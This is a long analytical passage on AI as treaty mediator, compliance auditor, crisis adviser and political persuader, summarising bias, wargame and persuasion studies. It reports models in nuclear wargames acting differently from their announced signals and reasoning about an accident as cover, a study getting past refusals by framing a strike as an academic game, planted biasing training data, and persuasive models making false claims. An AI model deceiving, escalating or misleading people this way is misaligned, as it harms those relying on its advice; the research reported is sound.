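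Governments also have more reason to lie about their preferences. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes people state their preferences sincerely, and ask whether participants would still act in good faith if the political stakes were real. Rankings limit exaggeration, because a government gains nothing by claiming to care a thousand times more than anyone else, but it can still rank an acceptable compromise last to help its favourite option.

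The territory example shows how lying affects a mediator. A would accept any share above 50, and B would concede up to 70 (probability 0.4) or up to 90 (probability 0.6), depending on what war would cost it. Suppose a mediator privately asks A for its minimum and B for the maximum it would concede, and proposes the midpoint. If A's stated minimum is higher than B's stated maximum, there is no proposal and they fight. If B answers honestly, A can expect these results:

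| A's stated minimum | A gets if B's limit is 70 | A gets if B's limit is 90 | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (the truth) | 60 | 70 | 66 |
| 70 | 70 | 80 | 76 |
| 90 | War, worth 50 | 90 | 74 |

A does best by claiming a minimum of 70. This is a lie, but the two countries always make peace. Without a mediator, A's best choice was to demand 90 and accept a 40 percent chance of war, so a mediator can be useful even when both sides try to deceive it. But if A thought there was more than a two-thirds chance that B's limit was 90, it would do best to claim a minimum of 90 and risk war again.

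B can lie too. If B's limit is 90 and it expects A to claim 70, B can also say 70 and concede 10 less. But if A says 90 while B says 70, they fight, even though both would have preferred a deal giving A anything between 50 and 90. No cleverer formula removes the problem entirely. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, acknowledges that parties will sometimes gain by lying to a mediator unless the mediator gives up many good deals.

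Forethought proposes making lies less useful to governments or making it harder for them to know which lies would help. In its design, each side has an AI delegate that learns what its government wants and speaks to a neutral AI mediator. The mediator receives private information from both sides, searches for deals and sends proposals back through the delegates. The governments then decide whether to accept. Negotiating over many issues could help keep governments honest, because a country that pretends to care about fish when it wants gas may receive a proposal that gives it fish.

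### What peace and climate negotiators have tried

The UN has used AI to consult the public in peace processes. Since 2020, its mediators for Yemen and Libya have used the platform Remesh to question large numbers of citizens in local dialects and analyse their answers as they arrive, according to IRCAI (2021), an AI research centre linked to UNESCO. UNSSC, the UN's staff college, describes a WhatsApp chatbot in Yemen that brought in more women and young people. The University of Birmingham's *A new kind of peacemaker* reports that more than 6,500 citizens contributed to Sudan's Tagadom process through AI-enhanced platforms.

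These systems help a mediator judge what people at home might accept, but none of them proposed terms to the warring parties. They reach only people who have a phone and feel safe enough to answer, which during a war excludes many people whose support a settlement needs.

African climate negotiators came closer to AI mediation when they met in Bonn in July 2025. In sessions that included interviews with an AI facilitator, they worked out their own positions and learned about the others'. The founders of the company that supplied the system report in a World Economic Forum article that 91 percent of participants discovered something they would otherwise have missed and that coordination took 60 percent less time. These figures come from feedback after the sessions, and the founders have a financial interest in the system.

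Tessler and colleagues call mediating treaties between states one of the more speculative uses of their AI system. They suggest that governments might use it for an early phase of negotiation and leave the details of high-stakes agreements to existing methods. This seems a sensible place to start, since governments can discard an early draft they dislike.

### Checking that states comply

Machines already help monitor some treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The organisation that monitors for nuclear tests uses software to detect events in seismic signals, and human analysts review those events.

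Newer AI systems could examine much more material and combine different kinds of it. To check a limit on missiles, a system might compare this month's satellite image of a base with last month's to detect a new building. It could then search customs records for unusual imports of missile parts. If country A reports exporting 500 tonnes of a restricted chemical to B, and B reports importing only 300, the system could flag the 200-tonne gap for investigation. It could also search every past inspection report and find that the same serial number had appeared at two bases in one week.

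False alarms limit what such a system can prove. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sites contain hidden violations, and the system catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other sites. It will flag 9 sites with violations and about 100 without, so only about one alarm in twelve will be right. These alarms would greatly help inspectors, who could visit about 109 sites instead of 10,000, but they would be a poor reason to accuse a government of cheating. A government that learned how the system worked could also disguise its missiles or falsify its customs records.

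Some agreements fail because a thorough inspection would reveal too much. Forethought proposes an AI auditor that would answer only the questions both sides had agreed to ask. If Russia and the United States each wanted to check that the other had stayed below 1,550 deployed warheads, both could give the auditor their complete records. The auditor would study them, ask for anything that seemed to be missing, and report whether each country was within the limit. It would also state how good its access had been and whether anyone had tried to mislead it. Both governments would receive the report, but neither would learn how many warheads each of the other's missiles carried. The auditor's operators would delete the data.

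The treaty would have to set the questions in advance, because enough yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret. Otherwise, a government could ask whether its rival had more than 1,024 warheads, then halve the remaining range with each further question. It could find any number up to 2,047 in 11 questions.

An auditor of this kind might one day help with agreements on AI itself. It could report whether a company had trained a model larger than a treaty allowed, without disclosing how the model worked. According to Chatham House, China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. A confidential auditor would keep these from American officials, but it would still have to see them. Chatham House also argues that the United States has no incentive to restrict its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and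 better monitoring would not create one.

Forethought's auditor is a proposal, and the organisation says really useful versions may need to be very reliable. The auditor would have to recognise forged records. Its hosts would need to know exactly what program it was running and that it kept no copy of their secrets. Forethought suggests researching how to prove what code is running on a computer in a room with both parties. For now, it thinks law firms and financial auditors are better places to experiment than arms control.

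Even a perfect auditor would not solve the commitment problem, because a state can openly break a deal once it is strong enough. Forethought also sketches an AI arbitrator that could release money from escrow when it found a violation. Two governments could each deposit a large sum in a third country and agree in advance to accept the arbitrator's rulings. A state that cheated would then lose money, though perhaps too little to deter it if it expected to gain a province. If the arbitrator's judgement decided who was paid, the AI would be steering the outcome with the governments' authorisation.

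### Whether models favour some countries

A mediator that predicts what each government will accept can unintentionally favour one side. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) looked for such favouritism using 722 UN Security Council records. In one of its five tests, four models voted on 66 failed resolutions as each of the five permanent members. A model scored +1 if it voted for a resolution that the country had opposed, −1 for the reverse error, and half a point for errors that involved an abstention. A total above zero therefore means that the model overestimated the country's support overall.

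| Country | GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI, US) | Llama 3.3 (Meta, US) | Mistral Small (Mistral, France) | Qwen3 (Alibaba, China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | −30.0 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| France | 17.2 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 13.5 |
| Russia | −30.0 | 1.8 | −4.8 | 1.5 |
| United Kingdom | 20.2 | 21.3 | 19.8 | 13.2 |
| United States | 16.0 | 21.0 | 24.5 | 22.3 |

All four models rated the three Western members as more cooperative than their votes showed. A mediator that made the same mistake would propose texts that the United States would reject. GPT-4o-mini also rated China and Russia as less cooperative than their votes showed, so it might dismiss a compromise that China would have accepted.

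The other tests require more cautious interpretation. When Choi and colleagues asked which country was more "uncooperative" or "irresponsible", every model, including the Chinese one, rated China less favorably than the study's benchmark. But the researchers calculated that benchmark from voting records using their own formula, and a country that votes for most resolutions may still be uncooperative in other ways. In another test, the models had to guess which country had vetoed a resolution that had actually passed. They usually named Russia, although GPT-4o-mini named the United States most often. Russia, counting the Soviet Union, has cast more vetoes than any other member, so naming it may be a reasonable guess.

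The four models are small or old compared with what a government would use now, and newer ones may predict votes better. But the results show that a model's bias need not match its maker's nationality. Qwen3, a Chinese model, overestimated American support by more than three times as much as Chinese support. Replacing an American model with a Chinese one would therefore not necessarily correct the bias.

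Human mediators are rarely neutral either. The United States was arming Israel when it brokered the Camp David accords between Israel and Egypt in 1978. But Egypt knew about that relationship and could allow for it. A government dealing with a biased AI model may not know which side the model favors or how strongly, and both could change with the next version.

### The "kill switch" dispute

Governments also worry about who controls the model. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration moved to block foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, on national security grounds, and Anthropic abruptly suspended access worldwide. The administration lifted the ban later that month. European lawmakers still took the episode as proof that Washington could cut off technology their countries relied on, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back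 on American tech*. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the United States "holds a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies".

In a cable dated 16 July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave American diplomats arguments against this view. He wrote that there was no government "magic button" and that pausing narrow uses of a powerful technology was not a kill switch. Washington did have to act through the company, but two countries using Fable to mediate a ceasefire that week would still have lost their mediator.

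The parties would notice if a company shut down the model, but they might never find out if it retrained the model, changed its hidden instructions or read what each side had told it. A rival of the United States has to consider both what an American company might do voluntarily and what the US government might force it to do. The same doubts apply to a Chinese model in talks that involve Taiwan or Japan. At a seminar on AI in peace mediation, Kristoffer Lidén of the Peace Research Institute Oslo raised concerns about the growing influence of technology providers (PRIO's *Can AI make peace mediation more inclusive?* (2026)).

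How much governments need to trust a neutral AI depends on its role. They can use a mediator they do not fully trust, because they can read a proposed treaty and reject it. A biased mediator could still leave one side with a worse deal. If A can accept any share above 50% and B can concede up to 70%, a mediator that secretly favoured A could propose 69% for A instead of 60%, and B would still prefer that to war. A confidential auditor needs much more trust, because one government cannot check the auditor's findings about another without seeing the secrets the auditor is supposed to protect.

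### Who should build the mediator

Rival governments could jointly train a model to mediate between them. Each would inspect the training data for examples the other had planted to bias the model in its own favour, though current methods may not find them all. The computers would run only with both governments' permission, so neither could alter the model alone, but either could shut it down by withdrawing permission. A joint project would need much of the cooperation that the mediator is supposed to create, so it seems more realistic for countries that already trust each other fairly well, such as two neighbours with a fishing dispute.

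A model with open weights, which anyone can download, is easier to arrange. Each government could keep its own copy and confirm that the mediator was identical, so no company could secretly change it or switch it off. But open weights do not make a model neutral. Llama, Mistral Small and Qwen3 all have them, and all three misjudged the Western powers' votes. Open weights also make it easier to lie to the mediator. A government could privately test thousands of false claims on its own copy to see which produced the best proposal for itself, and its rival could do the same.

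Alternatively, each side could use its own model. Both models would receive the same public documents and draft possible treaties, and the governments would consider only drafts that both models rated better than no deal. Neither government would have to trust the other's supplier. This would lose some of the advantage of a mediator, because each model would be given only its own government's limits. Agreement between the models would also be weaker evidence of a fair deal if they had learned the same biases from similar data.

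To check compliance with an agreement, each government could send its own AI auditor to examine the other's records on an isolated computer. The host could read the auditor's one-word answer before releasing it, to make sure it contained no secrets. A host that disliked the answer could refuse to release it, but the other government would learn most of what it wanted to know from the refusal.

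## Advice in military and nuclear crises

Governments can take weeks to study a mediator's proposal, but in a military crisis they may have only hours, which leaves less time to catch an AI's mistakes. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea.

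Nuclear-armed states differ in how they word their statements on human control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Trump administration made a similar promise in May 2026. In November 2024 President Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision itself. Russia said in 2026 that human judgement plays a decisive role, but it has opposed putting the term "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define it. India said in February 2026 that its nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan supports the principle. As of July 2026, these states had not agreed on definitions and were not holding talks on enforcing the principle.

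None of these promises would stop a defence minister from asking an AI whether a rival is bluffing. Even the promise about "informing" a decision requires only that people stay involved, and an officer who passes an AI's summary to the president would meet that requirement. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) warn that AI may shape the assessments and options that reach leaders even if leaders make every decision. They cite a *Washington Post* report from March 2026 that Anthropic's Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran.

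Researchers worried about automation in crises before language models could give advice. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, cites a 2021 study in which wargames with heavy computer automation more often led to nuclear use. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts a 2024 experiment in which Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models run invented countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the scenario. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025),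 a broader test of foreign-policy advice, found that advice varied widely between models and depended on which country they were advising.

### Twenty-one simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other a much larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

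Each turn, each model first wrote an assessment of the situation, its own judgement and its opponent's credibility, and then a forecast of the opponent's next move, with its confidence. With both texts available, it chose a public signal, declaring what it intended to do, and a private action, which was what it actually did. It picked the action from a list of 30 that ran from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional war and limited nuclear strikes to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides acted at the same time. The side that had escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. At nuclear levels, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would push an action one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident was told about it.

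At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) applies that figure to threats, but Payne's paper reports the same figure for actual use. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule pushed GPT-5.2's less extreme choices to the top of the scale.

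In the one game without nuclear use, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never escalated beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level on turn 4, and their game was over by turn 7. Rival governments could not assume that buying the same model would keep peace between them.

The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

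The models' actions often differed from their signals. Payne counted an action as matching its signal when the two were close on his escalation scale. By that measure, GPT-5.2 did what it had announced 75 percent of the time, Claude 72 percent and Gemini 50 percent. When GPT-5.2 departed from its signal, it usually did something milder. Claude kept to its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the middle of the scale, 70 percent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that he was surprised by how easily the models "grasped the potential of deception".

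The format made such gaps more likely because models had to give a signal and an action separately. By Payne's account, neither side saw the other's signal until both had acted, so a false signal could not mislead anyone on the same turn and could only affect the model's reputation later. Claude did consider in its written reasoning how opponents would read its behaviour, and after one accident it noted that the mistake could provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. The rules allowed it to tell its rival about the accident, and a government that wanted to calm a crisis would have done so.

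### Deadlines and the refusal to concede

Some scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The others had no deadline of their own and could run for up to 40 turns. The models' records, excluding games against themselves, differed greatly between the two groups.

| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
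| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games but lost all four that had no deadline, which would happen only about 3 percent of the time if deadlines made no difference. The same calculation for Claude's six wins also gives about 3 percent. But the deadlines came with different stories. In one scenario, the models read that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered", so GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the text as much as to the deadline. Still, it used nuclear weapons in both of its games in a scenario about mining rights, whose text mentioned a 15-turn limit but no nuclear weapons. Diplomats often face deadlines too, as the New START negotiators did.

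Deadlines also exposed a weakness in the models' forecasts. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had failed to follow through on a nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that its rival's resolve "may be cracking". Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won. Claude had the smallest average forecasting error of the three models, but a leader who had learned to trust its forecasts over ten turns would have been misled on the most important turn.

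In Payne's study, no model ever made a concession, even when it was losing, although the list of actions included eight, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. Payne describes this as a refusal to accommodate or withdraw. That is slightly too strong, because the models chose 45 times, in about 7 percent of their choices, to return all their forces to their pre-crisis positions.

The rules also gave the models little reason to concede. One side's gain was the other's loss, the players could not sign an agreement, and the side that escalated less usually lost ground. Fighting in Payne's game wore down both armies, but the score measured only which side was ahead, so no settlement could be better for both sides than fighting. The game therefore provides little evidence about whether these models would accept a deal that benefited both countries.

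### Where the aggression comes from

Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, ran a less restrictive game in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026). AI players handled a border crisis between two nuclear powers, with no list of moves to choose from and no set goals. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without the demonstrations. The analysts then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed.

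League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have established the cause. But if the cause is goals, the result is only partly reassuring, because governments in a dispute would tell an AI adviser their goals. A ministry that asked for ways to win might get very different advice from one that asked for ways to end the crisis without giving up its main interests.

Another explanation is the training data. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the classic books on nuclear strategy concentrate on threats and resolve and contain much less about how to accept defeat or stop a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and the private discussions in which officials voice doubts rarely reach the training data. A model trained only on the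 public record could therefore overestimate how ready both its own side and the enemy are to fight.

Memorised history can distort advice too. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever was happening in the game. An adviser with this fault would be most dangerous in a crisis that looked like a famous one but differed in some important way.

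### One question, asked five times

Jensen and colleagues, who work at the think tank CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, tested models' advice without a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and 25 each about arms control, stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and whether to build one's own. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country needed advice and adding a sentence or two of pressure. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers.

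In one scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The model could advise the country not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. When the country was the United States and the enemy was China, Gemini recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons.

| Model | Escalation: chose nuclear threat or use | Escalation: same answer all five times | Escalation: mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers | Arms control: declined to cooperate |
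|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 47% | 17% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 25% | 42% | 53% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 49% | 17% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 72% | 13% | 69% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 31% | 34% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 47% | 21% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 36% | 20% | 48% |
| Qwen3 | 16% | 37% | 27% | 52% |

Almost all nuclear answers were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did. GPT-5.2 recommended it in fewer than one answer in 10,000. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so at that rate GPT-5.2 would use a nuclear weapon in fewer than one game in 600. It used one in 64 percent of them. The two tests differ in many ways, but a gap this large means that the set-up matters a great deal, as League and Dawson suspected. A ministry therefore cannot approve a model for use in a crisis just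 because it rarely recommends nuclear use when asked single questions.

The answers often varied between runs. Across all eight models, the five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this variation came from a setting that adds randomness to a model's choice of words. A ministry could turn that setting down, but it would then see the same answer every time and might never learn that the model had been close to giving another.

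Gemini gave the most consistent advice on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent. The models tested are older than the ones a government would choose at the end of 2026. Newer models may well be more consistent, but that could just mean they recommend aggressive action more reliably.

Which country the models advised mattered more than the added pressure. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan, 17 percent for Russia and France, 12 percent for China and 10 percent for the United States. GLM's rate was 55 percent for North Korea and 13 percent for the United States. These gaps may reflect the countries' real nuclear policies rather than the kind of bias that other researchers found in models' predictions of UN votes. Pakistan's strategy includes threatening early nuclear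 use, and some answers for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But India and Pakistan could still describe the same situation to the same model and get different advice, and each would have to guess what advice the other had received.

A briefing's wording can also change the advice. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that some officials wanted a strategic nuclear strike. DeepSeek's rate of nuclear answers rose by 8 percentage points, and GPT-5.2's and GLM's rose by about 4. The other five models' rates did not change significantly. An official who favoured a strike could therefore influence some models by mentioning that view in the briefing.

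A model's advice can depend on the language and phrasing of the question. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same history of a conflict in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, as Jensen and colleagues report. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about launching a strike, but all nine answered when the choice was presented as a move in an academic game. Refusals would therefore give little protection against an official who knew how to phrase the question.

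### Advice on arms control

The arms-control questions bear most directly on coordination, since they were about whether a country should join or keep to an agreement that limits nuclear weapons or their spread. The models advised against cooperating in 41 to 72 percent of their answers. Averaged across the models, the rate was at least 59 percent for every nuclear-armed state, including 60 percent for the United States, 63 percent for China and 65 percent for Russia. Models that were cautious in a crisis did not always support arms control. Claude, for example, was among the least forceful on escalation but advised against arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

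The wording of the questions probably raised these rates. In one scenario, Russia has to decide whether to join a ban on nuclear tests. The option to refuse included a strategic reason, that a ban would limit progress on Russia's weapons, while the only reason included in the option to join was pressure from environmental and health groups. The scenario also included a warning that a ban might help rival states in the long run. Every arms-control prompt included an added opinion from local officials, so the results don't show how the models would have answered without one.

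The models also often refused when the answer they preferred wasn't an option. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of the arms-control questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. In real arms-control treaties, each side likewise accepts limits if the other does and allows inspections. The refusals are therefore poor evidence that AI advisers would oppose such treaties, but they do show that an official who offers a model only "yes" or "no" may get a "no" even when the model would support a conditional deal.

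The order of the options also affected some models' choices. Llama chose whichever option came second 65 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 62 percent of the time. An adviser that ignored the order would have done so about half the time.

The models were much firmer about whether a country should build its own nuclear weapons. At least 99 percent of each model's answers advised against it, even in scenarios where the country faced serious threats. Many governments and experts have argued for decades that more countries should not get nuclear weapons, and the models may have learned that position well. The models have no equally simple rule for whether a nuclear-armed country should accept limits on its weapons.

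### Would people do better?

Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so their results cannot show whether a panel of diplomats would be steadier. People also behave differently in a game than in office, where they have more to lose and can often wait. League and Dawson note that wargames give human players a strong bias towards action, since waiting leaves them with little to do.

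*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in American graduate programmes. Both played governments and other organisations in four crises, including tensions over Taiwan, the Middle East and Greenland, and chose economic, security and political actions from lists of three to six options. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent of the time in the second. Picking at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 percent of the time, depending on the length of the list.

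Part of the drop in agreement may come from the choice of crises. The models agreed with the students most about an American wildfire, and that exercise had only one round, so it raised the first-round figures but not the second-round ones. The students were not experts, and nobody measured how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other. Low agreement therefore shows that the models differed from the students, but not that they were worse.

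The students and the models both chose more severe actions in the second round, so escalation in a game is not unique to AI. The models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, even as their actions became more forceful. A minister who read only the explanations might think the advice was milder than it was.

### Unsteady advice in a ministry and in a treaty

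Suppose that in a particular crisis a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five and a conventional response otherwise. A president who asks once will get one of these answers by chance, and won't be able to tell from it how often the model would give the other. If five officials each ask once, there is a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one of them can tell the president that the AI supports a nuclear threat.

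Asking the model several times and counting its answers would help. With five runs, the chance that a majority recommends the threat falls to about 6 percent. But if the model recommends the threat 45 percent of the time, a majority of the five runs will recommend it in about 41 percent of cases, and the president would learn more from hearing that the model was divided than from hearing the majority answer. League and Dawson point out that repetition also cannot correct a consistent bias.

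If two allied governments each asked once for advice from the model that recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, they would get different advice 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Pozniak and Sania warned that a shared model could lead allies into the same mistake, but it could also divide them when they needed to act together.

A rival would find it harder to predict what the country would do. In Fearon's account, states know their own resolve, but a government that follows an unsteady adviser may not know how it will respond to a provocation until it asks the adviser, so it cannot honestly reassure its rival in advance. Unpredictability can frighten opponents into concessions, but Gemini, which described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool, had the worst record in Payne's games, with 4 wins and 8 losses.

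Treaty partners could limit the problem by agreeing on a procedure. Suppose two governments let an AI rule on whether a new building at a missile base breaks their treaty, and it finds a violation in 60 percent of runs. The losing side would want to run it again. The treaty would have to specify the model version, the wording and language of the question, the order of the options and the number of runs before any dispute arose. The governments would also have to agree on who writes the description of the building, because a single added sentence could decide a close case. Human judges can be inconsistent too, but a government that loses in court cannot have the same judges rehear the case until it wins.

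## Persuading leaders and the public

An AI with no authority over a treaty could still affect its outcome by persuading the people who have that authority. These include voters and legislators as well as ministers, because a treaty needs domestic support. In experiments, language models now persuade members of the public better than champion debaters do. Outside experiments, few people stay long enough to hear the argument, and researchers know little about whether ministers are as easy to persuade as the public.

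### How researchers measure persuasion

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI can raise support for a fisheries treaty. Volunteers first rate their agreement with the treaty from 0 to 100. A program then randomly assigns each volunteer to talk with either an AI that argues for the treaty or one that chats about something non-political. Afterwards, all the volunteers rate the treaty again. If average support rises from 45 to 57 in the first group and from 45 to 47 in the second, the effect is 10 points, because support would have risen by 2 points anyway. The researchers can ask again weeks later to see how much of the effect lasts.

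If everyone moved by exactly 10 points, only those who started just below the middle would change sides. An effect of 10 points therefore does not mean that 10 percent of people would vote differently. To measure the effect on votes, researchers have to count how many people switch.

### What makes a model persuasive

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), collected nearly 77,000 responses from British adults who talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Researchers from several universities and the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, published it in *Science* in December 2025. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points. A month after conversations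 with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the initial effect remained.

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its later training did. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive, but two versions of GPT-4o that probably differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also made a small, freely available model more persuasive by having it write at least 12 replies at each turn. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, then chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat an older version of GPT-4o. A foreign ministry or a lobby group could therefore build a persuasive model without a leading AI company's cooperation.

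Personal information about the listener increased persuasion by only about 0.4 points. Instructing models to supply facts and evidence helped far more, making them 27 percent more persuasive than a bare instruction to persuade did. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion.

About 19 percent of the claims were inaccurate overall, and when the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The errors do not seem to have persuaded people. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive, and that David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, suspects a model pressed for more and more facts runs out of true ones. A voter would still leave the conversation with false beliefs about the treaty.

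Other studies complicate this account. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive or tailored AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that telling models to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13.

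### Elections, adverts and expert persuaders

Opinions about candidates can be harder to move than opinions about policies. In an experiment published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate two months before the 2024 US presidential election. A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Rand, who also worked on this study, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign adverts. Waldron reports that among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposing voters' attitudes and voting intentions by about 10 points.

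Chen and colleagues tested seven newer models on 19,145 Americans and counted how many people took each side. Conversations with AI raised the share who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 14. The video lasted a minute at most, so part of the gap may come from the extra time people spent with the chatbot.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gave the models their hardest test. It compared them with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The best persuaders could win £1,000. The people being persuaded did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

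| Persuader | Effect on opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

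When the researchers asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. Maintaining support for a treaty that takes years to negotiate and ratify would therefore require repeated persuasion, and it is unclear whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

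AI can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the petition, so AI may be better at mobilising a treaty's supporters than its effect on opinion would suggest.

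The researchers paid people to take part in all these conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026) followed people for much longer. The researchers invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to join a chat platform, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. Eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect on their political views, even though they used the system far more than participants in the other experiments. Perhaps an AI that has to hide its aim cannot argue using dozens of one-sided facts.

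### A close referendum on a treaty

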